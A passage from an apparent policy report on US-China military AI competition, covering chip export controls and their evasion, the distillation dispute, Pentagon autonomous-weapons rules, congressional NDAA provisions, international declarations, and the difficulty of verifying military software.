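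Anthropic was able to resist partly because the government wanted Mythos. A small company whose product the Pentagon can easily replace has far less protection, even with the same legal rights.

### What Beijing can compel

Chinese law gives the state broad powers over companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when security agencies need data for national security or criminal investigations. A 2010 law lets the government requisition civilian property, with compensation, during a national mobilisation.

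The United States can compel companies too, but its powers are easier to contest. Regulations under the Defense Production Act generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, though no court has settled whether that argument would work. A Chinese company has no similar chance of winning a public case against the security services, because the Communist Party controls both the services and the courts.

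There is no well-documented public case of Beijing using these powers to force an AI company to work for the PLA. That may be because such orders are secret, or because Beijing rarely needs them, since many companies want military contracts and the PLA can download open models without asking. The licence for DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited military use "in any way", but a month later the company released its R1 model under a licence with no such restriction. There is no public evidence that the government asked for the change.

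The Chinese government can also punish a company without invoking a security law. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. The case did not involve military AI, but it gave other executives a reason to comply with the government before being ordered to. A senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported China's military and intelligence operations. That may be true, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is helping willingly or because it fears punishment for refusing.

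## Keeping dual-use technology from rivals

Outsiders cannot easily tell which Chinese companies help the PLA, so the United States restricts what nearly all of them can buy. Since October 2022 it has concentrated on chips for training and running AI models, and on the machines that make those chips. In 2026 the US government let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell a fairly powerful chip to Chinese companies, but the Chinese government kept most of the shipments out.

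### How an export control works

A government starts by choosing a chokepoint, meaning a product that the rival needs and that only a few friendly suppliers can make. AI chips are a good choice because Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on ASML's machines. Small drones would be a poor choice for the United States because China makes most of the world's drones and their parts.

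Officials then list the item, the buyer or both. For chips, American officials use a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

A company that wants to sell a listed item applies for a licence. Officials may judge each application on its merits or start from a "presumption of denial", under which they usually refuse.

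The government also has to stop buyers from passing the goods on. The United States claims authority over many foreign-made chips because their makers use American software or tools, so a reseller in Malaysia can break American law without dealing with an American. Enforcement is difficult because it depends on customs records, tip-offs and help from foreign police.

### Chip controls since 2022

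The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the October 2022 controls, which also covered supercomputers. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800, weakened chips it could still sell to China until BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits a year later.

The equipment controls have gaps. ASML has sold many of its older machines to China. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, uses them to make 7-nanometre chips, which are a few generations behind the best. It does this by printing some layers in several passes, which is slow and spoils more chips. Even so, SMIC plans to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026, according to the newsletter AI Central.

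In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened the chip controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000, including the H200. A seller may ship no more than one chip to China for every two it ships to American customers, and an American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The chips must not be sold for military use, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised remote access to them. That last condition depends heavily on Chinese companies, which would find it hard to refuse a request from their own security services.

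Washington approved sales of Nvidia chips to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. Beijing had been withholding approval for large imports, and about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong.

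Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. American rules require a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May. But a Malaysian data centre could buy the chips and sell computing time to Chinese customers. ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models this way, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*.

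BIS restricted this practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, the computing power of about 760 H200s, to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers.

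The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. AP's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Singapore had investigated possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the enforcement problem was partly diplomatic, and a stricter rule would not have fixed that part.

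### Restricted buyers, investment and research

A company on the Entity List, the US register of restricted foreign buyers, can get around the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the change that November as part of a trade truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

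CSET's study of Chinese contract awards found that most of the PLA's nontraditional vendors were not under US sanctions. Officials could add them to sanctions lists, but many are young companies with only two or three military contracts, and new ones would keep appearing. Listing every firm that might sell to the PLA would mean listing much of China's technology sector.

The US Treasury also restricts investment, because American investors can bring a young company expertise and contacts as well as money. Since January 2025 it has barred Americans from investing in Chinese developers of AI intended for military use or mass surveillance, or of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A company with 10,000 H200 chips could perform that many in about a month if it used 40 per cent of their nominal 16-bit speed. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025. Publicly traded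 shares are exempt, so American pension funds can still hold shares in Alibaba.

American limits on research ties with China are older and looser. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military-civil fusion. When the United States and China renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they left out critical and emerging technologies. Showing controlled technology to a foreign researcher inside the United States can count as an export, but published research is exempt, and AI researchers publish a great deal. Tighter limits could hurt American laboratories, which employ many people who first came from China as students.

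### What the PLA wants with American chips

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick reported in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that they had found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced US-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, evidence that the PLA wants the chips anyway.

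In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen export-controlled Nvidia H100s to help model how objects appear to radar-type and infrared sensors. In July 2024, another unit requested 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. The 2024 request shows that a military user may try to use restricted hardware through a cloud provider instead of buying it.

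The second route is through Chinese commercial models, many of them trained on American chips. McFaul and Bresnick describe one request for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles and another for a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions. The sixteen H100s were to run a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an Alibaba model. DeepSeek's best-known model of that size is a version of Meta's Llama that it trained further, so the DeepSeek model the laboratory wanted to run was probably partly American.

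Costello (2026) found similar demand in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, which traced a network of 374 companies and institutions, including shell companies. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, the same investigation counted 540 requests for specific chip models between 2019 and 2025, nearly half of them for the A100 and A800. Some of these requests came before the controls, so the total overstates attempts to evade them.

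Actual purchases are harder to find in public records. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. That is roughly $30,000 each, close to the usual price of an H100. The average depends on which chips were bought, but it gives no sign that the controls had made small purchases unaffordable.

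McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot measure how many American chips the PLA uses, and that many of the PLA's requests call for domestic technology. So Huang may be right that the PLA does not want to depend on American suppliers, but the documents contradict the idea that it has no use for their chips.

Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, and no export control is likely to stop every shipment of that size. Controls have a better chance of limiting the thousands of chips that a company needs to train a frontier model. McFaul and Bresnick's strongest argument is therefore that Chinese companies build the country's best models and the PLA adopts them, so slowing the companies should slow the PLA. This is plausible, but it means that the controls work mainly by holding back Chinese civilian AI, so American officials cannot credibly tell Beijing that the controls are aimed only at its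 military.

### The dispute over copying models

A developer can also gain from American technology without obtaining any chips, by using a method called distillation. It sends large numbers of prompts to a stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model on them. To the company that runs the stronger model, this can look like ordinary use by many customers.

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of AI distillation on an "industrial scale" since at least late 2024. As Chan Ho-him (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, the agencies described developers sending requests by many routes to gain unauthorised access, and buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. They said that Beijing was probably aware of this, which is a weaker claim than saying it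 ordered it. They named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, including on Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The two governments are partly arguing about different things. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

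It is less clear how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. CyberScoop reported that the US agencies called it the core of the developers' strategy and "not merely a supplement". But Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, told a House committee in April that a shortage of computing power had pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient designs. For instance, some of their models use only a small part of the network for each word. A competitor cannot copy such a design from a model's answers, so distillation cannot explain all of their progress.

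The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has suggested that models built on distillation may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). As a rough test, better detection should noticeably slow Chinese progress if the agencies are right about the core of the strategy.

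The US government has also restricted models directly. In June 2026 it limited access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for more than two weeks over national security concerns, according to The News International's *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the limits on 30 June after a review. Blocking foreign users prevents distillation more reliably than trying to detect it, but the developer also loses paying customers. In November BIS removed the standing control on exports of trained models, which the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced.

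Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 have been gaining ground in the United States, where some users see them as cheaper and more efficient than American ones, Chan Ho-him reported. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers does not have to send any data to China, so the main technical risk is a hidden flaw. Nearly 200 American start-ups have urged the US government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, arguing that a cutoff would make American companies less competitive, according to Chen and Li.

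### Beijing's countermeasures

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, metals used in the magnets of drone motors and missiles. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began to require licences for exports of seven of them, and in October it announced much wider controls that covered foreign products containing Chinese material, a method the United States had long used for chips.

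After talks with Washington, Beijing suspended the October controls but kept the April ones. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports the latest two-month extension of the suspension, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) lists what it covers. China has also paused a ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that China has paused curbs on three metals used in chips and munitions.

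| Control | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| US restrictions on affiliates of listed companies | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese controls of October 2025 on five more rare earths and some battery materials | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to 16 US organisations | Suspended for two months from 10 November |
| Chinese curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
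| Chinese licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force since April 2025 |

The matching dates show that both governments now bargain with each other over these controls. That weakens the American claim that its restrictions follow from security needs alone, because the truce did not remove the risk that a listed company will buy through a subsidiary.

China is also trying to make the American controls matter less. A state investment fund for the chip industry raised 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for its third round in 2024. In 2023 Beijing barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told data centres built with state money to use only domestic AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 per cent complete.

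### Are the controls worth it?

Supporters of export controls can point to a shortage of computing power in China. Kyle Chan told the House committee that Chinese developers, especially start-ups, have less computing power than their American rivals, and he attributed this to export controls, weaker domestic chips and less access to capital. The best Chinese models remain some months behind the American ones, which is a modest gap after four years of controls, though nobody knows how large it would have been without them.

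Domestic chips have not yet filled the gap. AI Central reported that Huawei aims to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. Each has about half the TPP of an H200, according to Huawei's published specifications, so the year's output would provide less raw computing power than the 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong. Ascend prices have recently risen about 20 per cent, another sign that demand exceeds supply.

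But Beijing now causes part of the shortage itself, as those 600,000 chips also show. When Washington allowed sales, Beijing limited them. Opponents of strict controls had argued that selling to China would keep its companies dependent on American technology, but sales cannot create much dependence if the buyer's government refuses them. Supporters, meanwhile, cannot credit American controls with a shortage that Beijing chose to prolong.

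Critics say the controls have sped up Chinese self-reliance. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have placed large orders. Restrictions on Nvidia surely helped Huawei win customers who would have preferred American chips. But China set up its state chip fund in 2014, eight years before the broad controls, so it would have pursued self-reliance anyway, though probably more slowly.

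The cost to American industry is easier to estimate. If Nvidia had kept selling at the rate of its last reported quarter, it would have earned about $9.6 billion a year from licensed chips in China. Only some of this is a real loss, because as long as advanced chips are scarce, Nvidia or TSMC can use much of the same manufacturing capacity for other customers. If supply catches up with demand, more of it will be a real loss.

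Smuggling weakens the controls but does not make them useless. Smuggled chips come without the manufacturer's support and, as in Russia's case, small orders are much easier to hide than large ones. Probasco and colleagues conclude that relaxing the controls would help the PLA develop AI for command and targeting. Their evidence supports this conclusion but does not show how much it would help, because they studied requests rather than working systems.

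The effect of export controls on mistrust is the hardest to measure, because China might have armed with AI at the same pace without American restrictions. But a government that loses access to a technology has reason to expect harsher restrictions and to build up its own supply before they come. In terms of Richardson's model, export controls may limit what China can build now while giving it another reason to arm later.

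## Rules and testing for military AI under competition

Limits on how a government uses its own military AI come mostly from national policies that a defence ministry can rewrite. Export controls limit only what a rival can buy, and international declarations on military AI are not binding. Neither the United States nor China signed the latest declaration.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

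The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It does not ban the weapons, but designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever commanders and operators use force. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual US defence policy law, explains that this does not require manual control, so an officer may study the area, decide to launch the weapon and then let it find its own target.

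A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before operational use. The undersecretary for policy and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times, joined by the undersecretary for research the first time and the undersecretary for acquisition the second. Developers must show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and military lawyers check that it can be used legally. Some weapons are exempt, such as operator-supervised guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship.

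The deputy secretary can waive the two approvals if there is an "urgent military need". Since the defence act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon has had to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and say how long it should last. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to report again if a waiver runs longer than planned.

Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum may have created a second way to avoid the requirements of Directive 3000.09. Its Barrier Removal Board can waive the Pentagon's own rules, including the directive, but Hegseth did not say whether the board could override the directive's provision reserving waivers for the deputy secretary.

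In June 2026, President Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The order gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required him to review it every year. It is unclear whether he met the deadline. The order calls for AI that respects the chain of command, but also for rules that keep up with "rapidly evolving capabilities", so an update could be stricter or looser than the 2023 text.

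The 2023 text also leaves a large gap by covering weapons but not software that recommends targets to people. It therefore largely excludes the Maven Smart System, which helped US forces strike about one target every four minutes, day and night, in the Iran war. That pace leaves less time for each decision, though it does not prove that anyone approved a strike carelessly, because many teams can review targets at the same time.

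Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check each other's work (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). In his view, a planner who gets a finished strike plan from an AI system can hardly find out how it weighed the considerations those people would have weighed.

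### What Congress wants to add

The defence authorization bill passes nearly every year, so members of Congress attach AI rules to it. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees have approved versions for fiscal 2027 that would regulate military AI in different ways. The House committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk, and the Senate committee approved its version by 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

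| | House committee | Senate committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method | The Pentagon must rewrite its own policy within a year | The law itself lists what systems must do |
| AI that recommends targets or plans | Explicitly included | Covered by general rules for military AI |
| Human role | Name the people who authorize, supervise and stop the use of force | Operators must be able to supervise, intervene and take manual control |
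| Failures | A programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Speed | A framework for deploying new models rapidly | The Pentagon should "maximize uses" of the technology |

The Senate committee's version would be harder for a defence secretary to weaken because it would write the directive's review process into law, where Hegseth's board could not change it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would also have to keep records of how they selected targets. But the committee did not address the existing waiver, so the Pentagon and Congress could disagree over whether it still applies.

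The House Armed Services Committee's version, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, has the wider reach because it covers systems that "materially influence" decisions about force, which would include software like Maven. It also requires "rapid revalidation", meaning quick new checks after a system changes. This matters for AI because a supplier may replace a model several times during one weapon's life.

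The Senate committee would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill.

The final law may be quite different. The House passed its bill on 22 July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House had released its own the same day. Both chambers still had to pass the same text.

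### European, British and Chinese principles

The EU's AI Act excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a dual-use product, such as an image-recognition system, to both factories and an army therefore has to meet the Act's requirements, but a version made only for the army is exempt. If the police later used the army's version, the Act would apply to that use. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so each government sets its own rules for its armed forces.

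Britain's defence ministry published five principles for military AI in 2022, including reliability and human responsibility. It rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but does not rule out other uses of AI in weapons. In 2024 it added more practical duties. For example, each part of the ministry must have a named senior officer who answers for the risks of AI there.

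China declared in a 2021 position paper that weapons must stay under human control. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, it proposed banning "unacceptable" ones, but defined them narrowly. To be banned, a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without any human intervention from start to finish, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and change its own behaviour in ways people did not expect. An army has little reason to want a weapon like that. Because a weapon would have to meet all five criteria, the ban would not cover a drone that selects and kills people by itself if someone could still shut it off.

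The American and British wording is also flexible, since commanders can interpret "appropriate" differently. The three countries can therefore all endorse human control without agreeing on whether a given drone is acceptable.

### Declarations and votes

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Countries that endorse it promise, among other things, to conduct legal reviews of new systems, test them throughout their lives and be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed it. They include Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, but not China or Russia (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, 2026). The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage from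 the revised text in November 2023.

The declaration came out at the first Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series, and each summit has ended with a voluntary statement.

| Summit | Countries that endorsed the statement | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
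| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The American refusal in A Coruña fits the Trump administration's wider policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration objected that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome" regulations, and it made countering Chinese influence in international bodies a priority. A government can test its weapons carefully without signing anything, so the fall in signatures does not directly measure how cautious governments are. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

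The UN General Assembly has voted by large majorities for more work on the subject, though its resolutions are not binding. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted for it, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. A year later the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI more generally by 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed. In November 2025 its disarmament committee approved another resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 to 5. This time the United States voted against, as did Russia.

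States have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons. They decide by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block an agreement. Many delegations favour a two-part treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the others. In September 2025, 42 states said that the draft text from the talks was a good enough basis for negotiations. The talks had to finish in time for a review conference in November 2026. No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force yet, and any protocol from these talks will bind only the states that ratify it.

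The most important bilateral statement came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two presidents had publicly agreed on any limit to military AI. American and Chinese officials had held their first government talks on AI in Geneva that May, without issuing a joint statement. The Lima statement does not define control or provide any means of verifying it, and it does not cover conventional weapons.

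### Does competition make armed forces less careful?

Hegseth's memorandum is the clearest evidence that competition leads states to accept more mistakes in return for speed. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he justified this trade-off by calling military AI a race. "Alignment" could mean that AI does what its users intend, or just that different offices agree with each other, but he accepted more mistakes on either reading.

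The Department of War memorandum orders officials to track how fast projects deploy AI, how much personnel use it, how it affects missions and how "objective" the models are. It does not require them to track how often a system fails. A serious failure might show up in the figures for mission impact, but only after the system was in use.

Fast replacement of models makes testing harder because a new model can behave differently from the old one, so strictly speaking testing has to start again with each replacement. Suppose the Pentagon wants to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 100 uses. If the tests are independent and realistic, it needs 299 in a row without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. For less than one failure in 1,000 uses, it needs 2,995. Meeting even the easier standard within Hegseth's 30-day limit would take about ten tests a day, which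 is easy in a simulator but expensive with real drones on a range.

The Pentagon has shrunk its independent testing office. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the military services to judge their own weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth reduced its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, while the Senate committee wants to give it new duties for autonomous weapons.

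The staff cuts are good evidence of less independent testing, but weaker evidence that competition caused it. Hegseth presented them mainly as a way to remove duplication and save money. An administration that wanted a smaller bureaucracy might have made them even if China had no AI programme.

Some drone tests have also been alarming. During a Navy exercise off California in the summer of 2025, one drone boat stalled and another hit it and ran over its deck, Reuters reported. In an earlier incident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software failed to carry out commands in another Navy test in May 2025.

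Tests are meant to find failures, so a failed test does not by itself show carelessness. The Pentagon paused a contract with one of the software suppliers after the collision, as a careful buyer would. The risk to the support boat's captain is more worrying, because it suggests crews were working close to boats whose behaviour nobody could yet predict.

Armed forces may stay careful even in a race, because their own troops are often the first to suffer when a weapon goes wrong. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery in the Gulf mistook a British Tornado for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Commanders who remember such cases will not want a drone they cannot trust near their own soldiers. Kempkey and colleagues think that wars create pressure to deploy AI hastily, but that the effect depends on how much speed and capability armed forces must give up for safety,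 and on how strongly they prefer reliable systems.

That preference gives weaker protection to civilians on the other side. A commander finds out quickly when software misidentifies a friendly aircraft, but may never learn that it misidentified a house. Commanders also have less reason to worry about a cheap drone that misses its target than about one that turns back toward them.

The directive also still requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons, and Hegseth's memorandum demands models for "lawful" uses. But the reviews depend on the lawyers who conduct them, and in February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks. Lawyers can also review only the current version of a weapon, and a later software update may change how the weapon selects targets.

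The Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted rules that largely follow a Democratic bill, so both parties have concerns about autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), introduced on 8 December, has sections on the testing office's leadership and annual reports, and on regional test centres.

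At the same time, members of Congress complain that the Pentagon is too slow. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, but also finds that lawmakers worry the Pentagon has not used the flexibility they gave it to buy faster. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI planning tools need congressional oversight, but that the hard part would be loosening the rules in time as the tools improve.

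Congress's earlier orders show how easily testing can fall behind deployment. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a standard way of assessing AI models, but the Pentagon has until June 2027 to design it and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. By then it could have spent two years installing new models under Hegseth's 30-day rule. The assessment requirement also covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. As Basumallik and colleagues observe, some of the most powerful systems may have far fewer.

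The change between two American administrations is the best evidence against a simple link between competition and carelessness. The Biden administration revised Directive 3000.09 and launched the Political Declaration within five months of imposing broad chip controls on China. It regarded China as its main rival, as its successor does, yet it kept the double approval and asked other countries to test their systems too. However, competition gives officials who dislike reviews a strong argument for skipping them, and Hegseth has used that argument.

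This comparison is also imperfect, because AI models were much less capable in early 2023 and the Biden administration therefore gave up less by waiting. There is also far less evidence about China. The PLA does not publish its test results or legal reviews, and outsiders can't tell whether it has become more or less careful in response to the United States.

### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

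A missile treaty can limit weapons that each side can count. New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia up to 700 deployed nuclear missiles and bombers each. Each side could observe the other's silos and submarines by satellite and send inspectors to bases to check the declared numbers. Building and hiding a large extra force would have taken years.

An autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely controlled one. If a treaty required a person to approve every target, an inspector could confirm that a drone's software required this approval, but the owner could load different software that evening. A single file might change thousands of identical drones within a few hours.

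Cryptography solves a small part of this problem. An inspector can compute a hash of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and later use it to check that a drone still carries that version. The check covers only what is on the drone at that moment, not what the owner will load in a war, when inspections are likely to have stopped.

Reading the software is not enough either, because a neural network is made up of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them how it will behave in every situation. Inspectors could run tests, but the owner would fear that they were learning how to fool the weapon. Vaynman and Volpe predict this trade-off between verification and secrecy for technologies that have many uses and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart.

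Limits on computing power would be easier to check, because the data centres that train frontier models need many chips and a lot of electricity. However, such limits would miss many AI weapons. The Russian V2U drone runs on a module that fits in a hand, and a state could train target-recognition software on far fewer chips than a chatbot needs.

### Narrower agreements

Some proposals avoid the verification problem by relying on measures that each side would want to take anyway. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists on military technology, suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. Their model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies agreed not to harass each other's ships and met every year to discuss what had gone wrong.

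An incident hotline would work in a similar way. If a software fault sent a drone boat into another country's waters, its owner could call at once to explain the fault and what it was doing to recover the boat. The other side could then wait instead of assuming an attack, and neither side would have to reveal any code.

The call helps only if the other state answers and believes it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A state that was attacking deliberately could also claim a malfunction to gain time. Records of a drone's decisions, like those the Senate committee wants, could make an honest explanation more convincing, though few armed forces would give a rival the full logs.

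Shared test standards would help prevent accidents. Governments could agree on what to test, such as how a drone behaves when it loses its radio link, and keep the results secret. Helping a rival with safety has a Cold War precedent. In 1962 an American official publicly described electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt them. The objection is that more reliable weapons are usually more effective, so some test methods would help a rival fight. For this reason, standards for stopping a weapon safely are easier to share than standards for hitting a target.

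Limits on AI in nuclear launch decisions have the best chance of agreement, because no government gains much from automating a launch. Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision when they agreed on little else. Governments disagree more about the use of AI in the steps leading up to it. In November 2025 the UN disarmament committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and both the United States and Russia opposed it. A president may keep sole authority to launch and still rely on software that reports incoming missiles. If that software is wrong and there are only minutes to decide, human control over the launch may not prevent a mistake.

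## How governments describe the competition

American officials call military AI a race and say they intend to win it. Chinese officials condemn the pursuit of military dominance but plan for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. Most other governments talk more about sovereignty, jobs or self-reliance. Such language can help a ministry get funding or a company defeat a safety law, and rival governments read it for signs of what a country will do next.

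### The United States: from leadership to dominance

The White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, his officials write that America "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must win it "just like we won the space race".

Earlier administrations also wanted to stay ahead of China, but in public they usually called this leadership.

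| Date | Speaker or author | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 | Trump, first term | An executive order on "maintaining American leadership" in AI |
| March 2021 | National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up | China's progress "should concern all Americans" |
| 15 January 2025 | Biden, farewell address | "America — not China — must lead the world" |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump, second term | An order to "sustain and enhance" America's AI "dominance" |
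| July 2025 | White House | "Winning the Race" |
| January 2026 | Hegseth | "the AI arms race" |
| September 2026 | Trump | "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" |

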